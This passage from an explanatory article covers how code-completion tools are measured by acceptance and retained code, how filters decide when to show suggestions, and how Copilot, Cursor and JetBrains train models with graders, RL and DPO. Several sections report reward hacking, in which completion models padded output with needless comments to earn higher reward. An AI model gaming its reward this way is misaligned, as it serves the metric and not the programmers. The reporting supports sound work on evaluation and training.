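| PHP | 31% | 45% | 32% | 31% |
| Go | 37% | 46% | 42% | 38% |

Go programmers accepted a smaller share of suggestions from the larger cloud model but got more of their code from completion. If JetBrains had looked only at acceptance, it would have judged the cloud model worse for Go. The comparison wasn't randomised, though, so people who use cloud completion may differ from those who don't.

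Windsurf's stricter version of the ratio, *Percentage of Code Written*, counts only new code that persists. It divides the code from accepted AI output by the sum of that code and the code developers typed by hand. Under its old name, the company reported 44.6% alongside 1.27 characters per opportunity. If every user action were a single typed character, 1.27 would correspond to 56% of the code (1.27 ÷ 2.27). The real share is lower partly because users edit and delete what they accept. Windsurf says it doesn't intend the percentage as an absolute measure of productivity.

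### What retained text leaves out

ARC is a count of characters, so it can rise while users keep a smaller share of what they accept. If suggestions grow from 40 characters to 60 and the share retained falls from 90% to 70%, users keep 42 characters of each accepted suggestion instead of 36, and delete 18 instead of 4. ARC rises by 17% if the number of acceptances stays the same. In its announcement, GitHub explained its 20% gain as more of each suggestion staying in the final code, but ARC alone can't establish that. Microsoft's later report distinguishes the number of characters retained from the share retained.

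A company that moves away from acceptance can therefore replace a bias towards short suggestions with one towards long ones. GitHub encountered the second bias when an early version of its completion model, trained with reinforcement learning, wrote overlong suggestions padded with comments. GitHub calls this reward hacking, which means earning a high reward without serving the reward's purpose. It added a penalty for unnecessary comments. GitHub doesn't link the padding to ARC, but ARC would have done little to prevent it, because a harmless comment is easy to leave in place.

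Longer suggestions don't automatically raise ARC, because users still have to accept and keep them. In Microsoft's project, training on more complete examples increased the average insertion from 38 characters to 59, but five of the later candidates still had significantly lower 5-minute ARC than the models they were meant to replace.

The waiting time is a compromise too. In the early Copilot data, users had already changed about two-thirds of the suggestions they would change within ten minutes by the 30-second check, so a short wait catches most of these early changes. A longer wait catches more mistakes but also more edits unrelated to the suggestion, such as a programmer changing her mind about the design. Ziegler and colleagues expected that after a while people would treat accepted code as part of the program and stop attributing its faults to Copilot.

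Retention, like acceptance, doesn't prove that a suggestion was correct, however long a company waits to measure it. The user may have missed the mistake or abandoned the project soon after accepting the suggestion. Deletion doesn't prove an error either, because a programmer may use a suggestion to work out what she wants and then write it differently. The suggestion helped her, but it counts as a loss under ARC.

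Recurring engagement isn't biased towards longer suggestions, because it doesn't measure the code. Someone who accepts one suggestion on Monday and another on Thursday counts as much as someone who accepts hundreds every day. A company can use this measure to detect that people are giving up on the feature, but not to identify which suggestions drove them away.

### Measures for agents

Users of an agent such as Composer no longer signal approval by pressing Tab. Cursor's *Real-time RL for Composer* instead reports that, in an A/B test of Composer 1.5, agent edits that persisted in the codebase rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-ups from users fell by 3.13%.

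The first is close to ARC and shares its weakness, perhaps in a worse form. A programmer can read one suggested line before she accepts it, but she may only skim an edit across ten files, so keeping the edit is weaker evidence that she checked it.

A follow-up message contains more information than a keypress, because the user may explain what went wrong. But the company first has to decide which messages are complaints, such as "the button still doesn't work", and which are signs of success, such as "Now do the same for the other page". Users who give up and repair the code by hand send no message, so if more users did this, the rate of dissatisfied follow-ups would fall and the agent would appear to have improved.

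## Predicting acceptance to decide when to show a suggestion

The simplest way for a company to use acceptance records is to train a second, much smaller model to estimate how likely the user is to accept a suggestion at that moment. The editor shows nothing when the estimate is low. The main model doesn't change, so any gain comes from interrupting people less often and running the main model less.

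### Copilot's 2022 filter

GitHub Copilot already had such a filter in 2022, as Parth Thakkar described in *copilot internals* after reverse-engineering its editor extension. Before sending a request to the main model, the extension computed a score from 11 features, including the programming language, the last character before the cursor, and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. If the score was below 15%, the extension didn't send the request. The filter doesn't seem to have applied to the separate panel that users could open to ask for suggestions.

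The score came from logistic regression, a simple prediction method that multiplies each feature by a fixed weight, adds the results to get a total z, and converts z to a number between 0 and 1 with the formula 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ). *A Transformer-Based Approach for Smart Invocation of Automatic Code Completion* (De Moor, van Deursen and Izadi, 2024) lists the weights. An accepted previous suggestion added 0.997 to the total, which multiplies the odds by about 2.7. A cursor position that scored 10% after a rejection would have scored 23% after an acceptance, enough to pass the cut-off with the same code on the screen. Brackets before the cursor mattered about as much. An opening round bracket added 0.932 and a closing one subtracted 0.999, presumably because a closing bracket often means the programmer has finished the expression.

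GitHub hasn't published what it trained the weights to predict. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, guess that it was the chance that a user would accept the suggestion. Their company, Cursor, changed its main model instead of adding a filter.

A filter like this can also make a product worse. De Moor and colleagues rebuilt it for their own completion tool, retrained its weights on that tool's records, and compared it with other filters in a two-week test with 34 developers. Acceptance was 1.42% with no filter and 0.62% with the Copilot-style filter, which blocked 29% of requests. An 84-million-parameter filter that also read the code around the cursor blocked 34% of requests, and acceptance was 1.44%. The size of the drop with the Copilot-style filter is uncertain because that result rests on a few dozen acceptances. Still, it gives little reason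 to think a handful of simple features is enough to decide when to show a suggestion.

### When a suggestion saves time

The right cut-off depends on how much time a good suggestion saves and how much a bad one wastes. Mozannar and colleagues turned this into a formula. Suppose a programmer needs V seconds to read and check a suggestion, and waits L seconds for it to appear. She accepts it with probability p and then spends E seconds editing it. Otherwise she rejects it and spends W seconds writing the code herself. Her expected time with the suggestion is

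V + L + p × E + (1 − p) × W

Without the suggestion she just writes the code, which takes W. Showing the suggestion saves time if the first total is smaller than the second, which simplifies to

p > (V + L) ÷ (W − E)

The top of the fraction is the time every suggestion takes, and the bottom is the time an accepted one saves. If checking takes 3 seconds, the wait is 0.5 seconds, writing takes 20 seconds and editing takes 6, the threshold is 3.5 ÷ 14, or 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance then saves 2.1 seconds on average, while one with a 10% chance wastes 2.1 seconds.

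The derivation assumes that editing an accepted suggestion is quicker than writing the code from scratch. It also assumes that the programmer either accepts or rejects each suggestion, which is nearly true, since Copilot users browsed alternatives for fewer than 1% of suggestions.

A third assumption, that a rejected suggestion doesn't help at all, is more doubtful. A programmer may see the name of the function she was trying to remember, reject the suggestion because its arguments are wrong, and still type the line faster. If this cuts her writing time from 20 seconds to 18, the threshold in the example falls from 25% to 12.5%, so a filter that doesn't account for this help will hide too many suggestions.

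The formula also counts only the time until she considers the code finished. If she accepts a faulty suggestion without editing it, E is zero and the suggestion appears to save her the full 20 seconds, even if somebody spends hours finding the fault a month later.

Nobody can compute the threshold exactly for each suggestion, because the times vary and the log doesn't contain most of them. Mozannar and colleagues' best model for predicting how long a programmer would take to check a suggestion explained only 13% of the variation. They therefore estimated only p and compared it with fixed cut-offs. This is safe if the cut-off is below the true threshold for every suggestion, since the filter then hides only suggestions that would have wasted time. But setting such a cut-off requires some knowledge of the times, which they couldn't predict well.

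### Hiding suggestions in Microsoft's records

A filter that uses the suggestion itself can be more accurate, but the company must then pay to generate suggestions that are never shown. Mozannar and colleagues reduce this waste with a two-stage method. The first model uses only the code and the programmer's recent actions. If its estimated probability of acceptance is close to 0 or 1, the system decides immediately, and if it decides to hide the suggestion, the main model doesn't run. Otherwise, the main model writes a suggestion and a second predictor scores it together with the code.

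They trained and tested the method on Copilot records of two weeks of Python work by 535 programmers at Microsoft. Given one accepted and one rejected suggestion at random, the second predictor scored the accepted one higher 78% of the time. Without information about the suggestion, the figure fell to 63%, not far above the 50% expected by chance. Overall accuracy was 81.1%, only slightly better than the 78.9% achieved by predicting a rejection every time.

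A filter only needs to be right about the suggestions it hides, though. At one setting, the method hid 25.3% of the suggestions in the test records, and programmers had rejected 94.7% of those. It made half of these decisions without running the main model, which avoided 12.9% of all generations. A stricter setting, which generated every suggestion before deciding whether to hide it, hid 52.9%, and programmers had rejected 91.3% of those.

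The table converts these percentages to counts per 1,000 suggestions, using the 22.5% acceptance rate in the test records.

| | No filter | Milder setting | Stricter setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestions hidden | 0 | 253 | 529 |
| Hidden, though the programmer had accepted them | 0 | 13 | 46 |
| Accepted suggestions still shown | 225 | 212 | 179 |
| Acceptance rate | 22.5% | 28.3% | 38.0% |

The milder setting seems worthwhile because it removes 240 unwanted suggestions and only 13 wanted ones. The stricter one removes 483 unwanted suggestions, but also a fifth of all the suggestions programmers had accepted. Its "91.3% correct" figure makes this loss easy to miss, because programmers rejected most of the suggestions in the records.

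Mozannar and colleagues project an acceptance rate of 45.6% for the stricter setting, higher than the 38.0% in the table, which comes from a direct count. They expect their figure to be an overestimate. Part of the difference comes from an arithmetic error. Their formula reduces the number of accepted suggestions by 4.6%, but the filter hides accepted suggestions equal to 4.6% of all suggestions shown, which is about 20% of the accepted ones.

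Even this figure comes from replaying old records, in which the programmers saw every suggestion. People who see half as many may pause at different points or write different code, in which case the records would not reflect how they behave. Mozannar and colleagues call for a study with real users to test whether the method makes programmers more productive. They had shown early versions of the work to GitHub, which then built a minimal version into Copilot.

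### What the programmer was doing

The predictor's mistakes may have more to do with the programmer than with the code. For *Reading Between the Lines* (2022), Mozannar and three colleagues recorded 21 programmers using Copilot. The programmers then reviewed their own sessions and labelled what they had been doing at each moment, choosing from twelve states such as thinking about the code or looking at documentation. The researchers later predicted responses to 1,096 suggestions, with 61.9% accuracy from the ordinary records alone and 83.6% when they added the labels.

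The labels may make the second figure look slightly stronger than it is, because participants chose them afterwards, when they could see how they had responded. But the difference is large and suggests that acceptance depends only partly on what people think of the suggestion. A company that treats every rejection as a sign of bad code will train its model to avoid some good code.

Some rejections in that study look like problems of timing or visibility. Mozannar and colleagues found that the suggestions predicted least likely to be accepted included single punctuation marks, which programmers may not have noticed, and the endings of words they were already typing, such as "agonal()" for "diagonal()".

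Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, studied about 66,000 suggestions made to 113 developers at a large technology company. The two most useful predictors were the developer's past acceptance rate and the version of the editor, which roughly tracked the version of the model behind it. Using these and ten other features, a small neural network predicted responses with 97.3% accuracy, while predicting a rejection every time would have been about 90% accurate. The length of a suggestion and its similarity to the code above it didn't differ significantly between accepted and rejected suggestions.

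The suggestion itself also matters, however. In Microsoft's records, the two most important features were the suggestion's length and Copilot's confidence in it, and Jiang and colleagues had no measure of confidence. They also tested their network on later records from the same company, so it might do much worse with unfamiliar developers.

A filter that relies on users' past responses treats them unequally. Someone who has rejected many suggestions sees fewer new ones, even if the model has since improved or they have moved to a project where it works well.

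The company in that study was using its own filter, which performed badly on the same test. It was right 57.4% of the time and recognised only 15.3% of the suggestions that developers accepted, so applying it strictly would have hidden the rest of the suggestions they wanted.

### JetBrains' trigger and filter

JetBrains has published the most detailed test of such filters on real users. Users saw only 31% of the completions its main model generated, often because they had typed something else in the meantime. They accepted 31% of the ones they saw, so about nine in ten generated completions were not accepted.

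*Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* describes two small models meant to reduce this waste. A trigger runs before the main model and uses 120 features, such as how fast the user is typing, to decide whether to block the request. A filter runs afterwards and uses a few hundred more features of the context and the completion to decide whether to hide the completion. Both consist of boosted decision trees, a long series of small trees, each correcting errors left by those before it.

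JetBrains first compared the trees with transformers, the type of network behind language models, on 28,000 recorded completions from 98 of its own staff. The transformers could also read the code. At some settings they blocked more generations while losing less completed text, but the trees did more to raise the acceptance rate and reduce cancellations. JetBrains deployed the trees, partly because it couldn't guarantee that transformers would run fast enough on every customer's computer, and partly because a model trained on code might reveal some of that code.

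The offline tests also showed that the best way to divide decisions between the trigger and the filter depends on the language. Leaving more decisions to the filter worked better for Kotlin, while for PHP the trigger sometimes did better, although it had less information.

The A/B tests gave these relative changes. An asterisk marks a result that JetBrains couldn't distinguish from chance.

| | Filter, Java | Filter, Python | Filter, Kotlin | Trigger, Kotlin |
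|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users in the two groups | 151 and 127 | 111 and 94 | 95 and 62 | 1,740 and 1,771 |
| Acceptance rate | +46.5% | +32.9% | +47.6% | +2.7% |
| Cancel rate | −36.7% | −15.5%* | −35.0%* | −4.5% |
| Ratio of completed code | −9.6%* | −14.0%* | −13.9%* | −2.4% |
| Completions generated | – | – | – | −13.8% |

A 46.5% increase would raise an acceptance rate of 30% to about 44%. Not all of the increase came from predicting acceptance, because the filter also applied fixed rules, such as hiding code that wouldn't compile.

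The ratio of completed code, JetBrains' main measure, fell in every test. None of the three falls with the filter was statistically significant, but the groups were small and the ratio fell all three times, so the filter probably reduced it. The trigger test had about 3,500 users, enough to detect a fall of only 2.4%. Whether the filters were an improvement therefore depends on how much the missing completions were worth, and neither measure includes the time people saved by not reading the bad ones.

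The trigger saved less computation than the share of requests it blocked would suggest. It blocked about 20% of the requests it received, but the number of completions generated per user fell by only 13.8%, so the editors must have made about 8% more requests than before (0.862 ÷ 0.8 = 1.08). JetBrains explains that users behave differently when the completions change, which creates more opportunities for completion. For example, a programmer who sees no suggestion keeps typing, and her next keystroke may trigger another request. Replaying old records can't account for this effect.

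### Counting the cost of reading

Researchers at Meta AI tried to measure directly how much time an interruption takes, for ordinary text rather than code. In *Sequential Decision-Making for Inline Text Autocomplete*, Chitnis, Yang and Geramifard (2024) used RL to train models to decide when to suggest the rest of a word. The reward was the writing time saved by an accepted suggestion, minus the time needed to move the eyes to it and read it. The eye-movement and reading time was still subtracted when the writer ignored the suggestion.

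In simulations with an ideal user who accepted every correct suggestion, the best RL model earned an average reward of 9.37. A simple rule that showed any suggestion the language model rated above 0.3 in probability earned 9.27, a difference within the margin of error.

Chitnis and colleagues then asked nine people to type 42 sentences with and without suggestions, and compared how long each person took to press the same next key each way. A correct suggestion delayed the keypress by about 9 milliseconds and a wrong one by about 50. Longer suggestions caused no measurable extra delay.

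Because showing a suggestion takes so little of the user's time, the best cut-off in the simulation was zero, so the program should always show its top suggestion. The simulation assumed that writing a character takes 521 milliseconds, a figure for handwriting recognised from muscle signals. At that speed, a suggestion that completes three letters saves over a second and a half, so it's worth showing if the chance of acceptance is above about 3%. Typing is faster, which raises the threshold, but it would still be low.

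This doesn't transfer well to programming. The participants were copying sentences, so they had no train of thought to interrupt, and recognising a word is much easier than checking a line of code. In the earlier example, the programmer needed 3 seconds to check a suggestion, 60 times the delay from a wrong word. Chitnis and colleagues also point out that real users dislike constant suggestions even when these would save them time, so a filter that minimises typing time could still annoy them.

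### Suggestions that nobody sees

When any of these filters hides a suggestion, the user can't accept or reject it, so the log doesn't show whether the filter was right. If a company retrains the filter only on suggestions that users saw, the filter learns nothing about the ones it hides. Suppose a filter wrongly predicts that programmers will reject suggestions in test files. It stops showing them there, so the log has no acceptances that could correct the error, and the acceptance rate elsewhere looks excellent.

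Research data can have the same gap. Mozannar and colleagues used records from the August 2022 version of Copilot, and Thakkar found the filter in a version from June. The August records therefore probably lack many of the moments when Copilot's filter blocked a request.

The usual remedy is to show a small random share of the suggestions that the filter would hide. Suppose a filter would hide 30,000 out of 100,000 suggestions, and the company shows 5% of those anyway, or 1,500. If users accept 300 of them, the company can multiply by 20 and estimate that the filter would wrongly hide about 6,000, with a margin of error of roughly 600 either way. In exchange, users see 1,200 extra suggestions that they didn't want. The company can also train the filter on this random sample, which covers the kind of suggestions for which it otherwise has no examples, provided that each one gets 20 times the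 normal weight.

Chitnis and colleagues did something similar in their simulations, training the best RL model on data from the simple rule with a random action 5% of the time. JetBrains instead switches off its existing models to collect unbiased records for new ones. This gives complete data but seriously worsens the product for the users involved, so JetBrains has much less training data for its filter than for its trigger.

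Users can also reveal a filter's mistakes by asking for a suggestion when none appears. De Moor and colleagues counted every manual request as a sign that the developer wanted a suggestion, even if the developer then rejected it. Requests that ended in rejection made up 47% of the positive examples in their test data, and a filter trained only on acceptances would have treated them as failures. Manual requests don't reveal every missed suggestion, though, because a programmer who doesn't know that the model could write the next ten lines won't ask for them.

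## Building training data and graders from usage records

A filter can hide a bad suggestion but can't replace it with a better one. For that, a company has to retrain the main model. It can do this offline, without involving live users, by gathering records over weeks or months, turning them into training examples or using them to build a grader, and then training the next version.

### From pull requests to recorded sessions

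The model that GitHub trained on pull requests tended not to edit unfinished code, including the line the user was typing. This is surprising because pull requests contain almost no cases where the right answer is to change nothing, so training on them should make a model edit too much. A likely explanation is that pull requests show finished files both before and after a change, so the training data had no examples of someone continuing a half-typed line.

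The sessions that GitHub then recorded from volunteers are full of half-typed lines. *Building Long-Distance Next Edit Suggestions* (Duvvur, Mittal and Simmonds, 2026) explains how Microsoft turned such sessions into examples for a model that predicts where in a file the next edit belongs. A program replays each session and stops at every cursor movement. The code and recent edits at that moment become the input, and the cursor's next location becomes the answer.

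This model had the opposite fault. Staff who tried it found that it jumped around the file constantly, because the data contained far fewer examples of staying put than of jumping. Replay tends to produce this imbalance because the recording includes movements but not decisions to stay. The team added examples in which a jump would make no sense, such as when a variable name was half-typed, and the retrained model was more accurate at both jumping and staying.

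Users still rejected distant suggestions more often than nearby ones, so the team added a stage of reinforcement learning. The reward was higher when the predicted location was closer to where the programmer had actually gone next, and lower when the model made unnecessary jumps. Nobody had to label any data. Users of the new model rejected fewer suggestions and wrote more code with the suggestions they accepted.

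This reward measures what programmers do, which can differ from what they should do. Suppose a programmer renames a function but forgets to update one of the five places that call it. A model that points to the forgotten call has found a real bug, but it loses reward because her cursor never went there.

### Choosing 17,454 examples

*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* describes the most complete public method for training a model on usage records. Its SFT dataset has only 17,454 examples, and in 45% of them the correct answer is to make no edit.

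About half the examples (8,447) come from the older next-edit data, converted to a new format in which the model answers with a list of patches, each giving a file, a line number, the lines to delete and the lines to add. Another 8,447 teach the model to propose several edits at once, which the older data rarely showed. The last 560 are earlier models' faulty patches, repaired by a language model.

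One way Microsoft's engineers turned single-edit examples into the multi-edit ones was to start the prediction earlier in the sequence of edits. If a programmer made edits A, B and C, the model predicts C from A and B in the original example, but predicts B and then C from A alone in the new one. A language model checks that the edits belong together.

The other way is to move forwards by applying edit C, having the strongest existing model predict the next edit, and adding the prediction to the answer if the patch is valid. The program can repeat this until the answer has ten patches. No programmer made these extra edits, so the new model learns partly from an older model's predictions of what users would do.

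The engineers also tried selecting examples with fixed rules, but the resulting data didn't improve training. Recorded outcomes were useful hints, but not proof that an edit was a good training example. A rule such as "keep every edit that the user accepted and left in place" would include a poor edit that nobody looked at again. It would also exclude a good edit that the user dismissed because she was busy.

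A language model checks every example against 14 criteria, including whether the edit is correct, whether it is necessary and whether it fits what the programmer has been doing. Examples with no edit go through a separate filter, because deciding whether to interrupt someone is a different problem from judging an edit. The engineers made this filter lenient. Models did better with real users when the filter accepted no-edit examples in which it was unclear whether the programmer wanted an edit.

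### A reward of 0 or 1

SFT mainly taught the model the patch format and the basic editing behaviour. RL then used a larger set of 65,914 examples, only 21% of them without an edit, since the grader could now teach the model when to stay silent. Once the grader has marked the model's eight attempts at an example, the weights move in the direction

∇J = E[ Σⱼ ∇ log π(yᵢⱼ | xᵢ) × (Rᵢⱼ − bᵢ) ]

Here xᵢ is the task, yᵢⱼ is the model's j-th attempt at it, and π(yᵢⱼ | xᵢ) is the model's probability of producing that attempt. ∇ log π is the change in the weights that would raise this probability fastest. Rᵢⱼ is the reward, bᵢ is the baseline for the task, and E is an average over tasks and attempts.

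If the baseline is the average reward and two of the eight attempts pass, the baseline is 0.25. Each pass then has a weight of +0.75 and each failure −0.25, so training moves the model strongly towards each success and slightly away from each failure. If six pass, the weights are +0.25 and −0.75, and the failures have the stronger effect per attempt. If all eight pass, every weight is zero and the task doesn't change the model.

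The program leaves out tasks that are too easy or too hard. The upper limit on the pass rate is between 90% and 95%, which with eight attempts removes only the tasks the model always passes. The lower limit is between 20% and 50%, depending on the source of the examples. At 50%, the program drops any task the model passes fewer than four times.

The grader follows a different procedure depending on whether the recorded answer and the model's attempt contain an edit.

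| Recorded answer | Model's attempt | How the grader sets the reward |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | No edit | Always 1 |
| No edit | Edit | Always 0 |
| Edit | No edit | A language model scores the decision to stay silent; 0.5 or more passes |
| Edit | Edit | Fixed rules can fail the attempt; otherwise a language model scores it, and 0.8 or more passes |

The data has the most influence in the first two rows, where the recorded answer alone sets the reward. In the last row, the recorded edit is only an example of a good answer, and the model can pass with a different one. The fixed rules reject outputs such as patches with an invalid format and edits that prevent previously working code from compiling.

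The rules can be too strict. The engineers had 17 rules for a well-formed patch. Checkpoints penalised during training only for serious violations generally did better on a test of whether completed code works than checkpoints penalised for every violation, possibly because some harmless inefficiencies help the model. For example, a patch that deletes a line and adds it back unchanged may give the model room to consider an edit before moving on to a better one.

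### Extra graders for single faults

Staff testing an early version noticed that the model often wrote the right code in the wrong place. For example, a programmer might add a "password" field after "email" in one part of a file, and the model would then suggest adding it before "email" in another. The main grader didn't catch this reliably. It already had 14 criteria, and Microsoft's engineers were reluctant to add another instruction because they suspected its other judgments would get worse.

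The engineers built a separate grader that checks only for this fault and runs only when an edit inserts something. If it detects the fault, the reward is 0, whatever the main grader's result. They call this technique grader boosting. Only 355 repaired examples of the fault existed, so the engineers also repeated each one five times in the training data. During the training stage with both changes, the share of insertions that passed the new check rose from 73.2% to 76.9%. The engineers can't separate the effect of the grader from that of the repeated examples.

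When they later trained the model to complete code at the cursor, they added a grader for completeness. It fails a function signature without a body, or a test that checks nothing, if the recorded answer included the missing part. A short suggestion can still pass if it is complete.

Each extra grader can only turn a pass into a failure, so it adds a risk of rejecting good work. If three such graders each wrongly failed 5% of good attempts, independently, together they would reject about 14% of them (1 − 0.95³). Running each grader only on relevant edits reduces these errors.

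### Calibrating the grader on past acceptances

Users' acceptances and dismissals enter the Copilot recipe mainly through the main grader's written instructions. Microsoft's engineers took recorded suggestions with known outcomes and had the grader judge each one. They then sorted the results into four groups:

| | Grader passes it | Grader fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Good, according to the record | True positive | False negative |
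| Bad, according to the record | False positive | True negative |

A coding agent looked at random examples from each group, searched for patterns in the grader's mistakes and rewrote the instructions. The grader then judged all the suggestions again. After 24 rounds, false negatives had fallen by 8.4% and false positives by 1.1%, and the error rates had almost stopped changing.

These gains are modest and may overstate the improvement, because the engineers measured them on the same suggestions the agent had used to rewrite the instructions. Some of the new wording may fit only those examples.

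The grader became better at passing suggestions that users liked but hardly better at failing those they didn't, as you would expect if many dismissals have little to do with the code.

Calibrating a grader against user acceptance also brings back the problem that users accept suggestions with bugs they haven't noticed. Suppose that users accepted 1,000 suggestions and that 50 of them contain such a bug. A grader that catches all 50 is marked as having 50 false negatives, while one that misses them appears more accurate. The agent may read one of these examples, see the bug and leave the grader's instructions alone, but it could still improve the measured accuracy by making the grader accept bugs that users miss.

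This influence is at least easier to inspect and correct than the effect of a direct reward for acceptance, which is spread across billions of weights. Instructions are ordinary text, so an engineer who finds that the agent has added a preference for short suggestions can delete the sentence.

### Padding with comments

A model can also exploit a grader's standards to earn reward without doing useful work. An early version of GitHub's completion model, for example, padded its output with comments. The model's reward had three parts: quality (code that compiles and follows the project's style), relevance (staying on the task), and helpfulness (saving the programmer effort).

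Comments could do well on these measures because they can't stop code from compiling, are usually about the code next to them, and look helpful. Their main drawback is that someone has to read them, which none of the three goals directly covers. GitHub's later penalty for comments does, but the company hasn't published how common the padding was before or after.

Microsoft's engineers saw the same behaviour when they wanted the newer model to propose several edits at once. They tried adding a bonus to the reward. One version subtracted 0.1 from the language model's score if an attempt had a single edit, and added 0.1 if it had two edits and the score was at least 0.7. It then raised the result to the fourth power to favour the best answers more strongly.

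If an attempt makes one useful edit and scores 0.7, the penalty lowers the score to 0.6, and the reward is the fourth power of that, 0.13. If the model adds a pointless comment as a second edit and still scores 0.7, the bonus raises the score to 0.8, and the reward roughly triples to 0.41.

The models did learn to add trivial comments. The engineers compared nine candidates trained with some form of the bonus against nine trained without it. The median number of edits per response was slightly higher with the bonus (1.41 against 1.33), but the median acceptance rate was lower (30.7% against 34.4%) in an offline test where a language model estimates how users would react. Contrary to this pattern, the estimated rejection rate was also slightly lower with the bonus, and the two groups differed in other ways. The engineers make no statistical claims for the comparison, but they dropped the bonus.

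GitHub solved its problem by adding a penalty for needless comments, while Microsoft removed a bonus for extra edits. Such a bonus encourages the model to make more edits, whether or not they are useful. The penalty doesn't encourage additions, although it may also discourage some useful comments. Microsoft's final grader uses fixed rules mainly to fail attempts, and a language model judges which ones should pass.

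### Mellum's preference pairs

JetBrains used a language model's scores to make preference pairs for DPO instead of a reward for RL. It had Mellum write the completions for each gap with different amounts of randomness, so that they varied, and it cut some long examples into shorter pieces. DPO then trained Mellum to reduce this quantity, the loss, on each pair:

loss = −log σ( β × [ log(π(g) ÷ π₀(g)) − log(π(b) ÷ π₀(b)) ] )

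In this formula, g is the good completion and b is the bad one. π is the probability of a completion under the model being trained, and π₀ is its probability under the model before DPO. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, as in Copilot's 2022 filter. β controls how strongly the preference counts.

At the start the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the good completion and halves that of the bad one, the difference in brackets becomes log 4, or 1.39. With β at 0.5, the loss falls to 0.41. The loss depends only on this difference, so it can also fall when both completions become less likely, as long as the probability of the bad one falls by a larger factor.

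On JetBrains' own benchmark, DPO raised the share of completions that exactly matched the original code from 30.4% to 42.7%. Pavlichenko and colleagues argue that shorter outputs alone can't explain the gain. But an exact match requires the model to stop in the right place, and after DPO the average completion was closer in length to the original code. Much of the gain may therefore come from better stopping, which is useful in an editor but doesn't mean the model writes better code.

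The public test results support this reading. The multi-language model's score on a test of filling gaps in Python functions fell from 55.9% to 53.8%, and its exact-match rate on a next-line test fell from 28.5% to 24.4%. Its score on a third test hardly changed.

Pavlichenko and colleagues describe the DPO stage as using feedback from real-world scenarios, but they mention user data only as a possible later addition. This stage trained Mellum on the preferences of the language-model judge rather than those of users.

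The researchers also had people rate how useful completions were, to test how well a language-model judge agrees with human ratings. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. On completions of several lines, the judge scored 0.50, and the simple program that counts matching lines for JetBrains' benchmark scored 0.61. On single lines, both scored 0.57. However, the program needs the original code for comparison, while a judge can also score completions that have no correct answer.

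### Learning from users' corrections

When a user accepts a suggestion and then corrects it, the two versions form a preference pair that no judge has to label, since the corrected text is the better one. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways to learn from such corrections.

The simplest way to train on user edits is SFT with the corrected text as the target. DPO can instead use the model's suggestion and the user's correction as a pair, with the correction preferred. In RL, the amount of editing can serve as a penalty. The researchers measure it as the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into the other, divided by the length of the original response. For example, if the model writes "Hi Anna please send the report" and the user changes it to "Dear Anna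 please send me the report", the user has replaced one word and inserted another. Counted in words, that is two edits to a six-word text, so the penalty is 0.33.

The best method depends on how thoroughly users correct the model's responses. If they fix everything they dislike, the corrected text is an excellent training target. If they fix only the worst problem, SFT trains the model to write half-corrected text. Misra and colleagues derive a bound on the error of SFT that includes a term depending on γ, the smallest chance that a user turns a response into the best possible one. This term shrinks as γ approaches 1, but collecting more data doesn't remove it.

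DPO avoids this term because it needs only the direction of the change, and an incomplete correction is still better than the original. The proof assumes that users are more likely to change a worse text into a better one than the reverse, in proportion to how much better it is. It also assumes that the recorded responses cover the kinds of text the new model might write.

To test this, the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write summaries and emails. A larger language model played the user, with a hidden list of preferences such as bullet points and brevity. A "strong" user corrected the text to satisfy the whole list, while a "weak" user corrected it to satisfy only a few preferences each time. After training, every model wrote 200 texts for a strong user. The table shows the average amount of editing, so lower is better.

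| Training method | Summaries, strong user's edits | Summaries, weak user's edits | Emails, strong user's edits | Emails, weak user's edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| SFT | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| SFT and DPO together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Switching between models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

The results for SFT on summaries fit the theory well. Thorough corrections almost halved the cost, while partial ones hardly changed it. DPO was less predictable: it did best on emails, but with thorough corrections to summaries it was worse than no training. DPO models tended to repeat themselves until they reached the output length limit, and the researchers had to cut off the repetition before scoring.

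Training on both losses at once gave by far the best summaries. SFT probably keeps the model close to text that the user had approved, while DPO trains it on what to avoid. The method in the last row trains all three models and then gradually favours whichever one's output needs the least editing. Misra and colleagues recommend this method because it has the smallest worst-case gap to the best method, 0.159. But the worst-case gap for SFT and DPO together is 0.161, so the experiment gives no real reason to prefer either. They didn't test the RL method, which they found hard to implement.

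It is unclear how much of this would carry over to a code editor. The simulated users edited every text according to a list, but a programmer's changes to accepted code may be unrelated to the suggestion, and she dismisses a bad enough suggestion without correcting it. Misra and colleagues propose a study with real people next.

The theory defines the ideal model as one that keeps the expected amount of editing low without moving too far from the original model. This definition leaves out correctness. A wrong date in an email adds one edit if the user spots it and none if she doesn't. Corrections contain the answer the user wanted, so they are more informative than a Tab press to accept a suggestion, but both are limited by what she noticed.

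### Graders compared with raw acceptance

A company that trains as Microsoft does needs a grader, because a user sees at most one of the model's eight attempts and the company has no record of how the user would have reacted to the others. A grader can score all eight and check for errors that a busy programmer would miss.

There is good evidence that this improves correctness. Microsoft's engineers tested the model before and after its first two stages of RL by removing pieces of short Python programs, asking the model to fill them in and running unit tests on the result. The share that passed rose from 79.6% to 92.0% when a single line was missing and from 53.9% to 75.9% when several were. No language model scored these tests, so the model hadn't merely learnt to write code that its grader rated highly.

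Part of the gain may still come from the grader's ability, since it is a much more capable general model. The engineers didn't try a weaker grader to see how much this matters, so a company with a good recipe but a poor grader might not get the same result.

The same general model also filters the training data, sets the rewards and judges most of the offline tests. If it misses some kind of mistake, it can miss it at all three stages. In a similar case at Microsoft, two early candidates met their targets in offline tests and in an A/B test with users, but people who tried them by hand found duplicated code and insertions in the wrong place.

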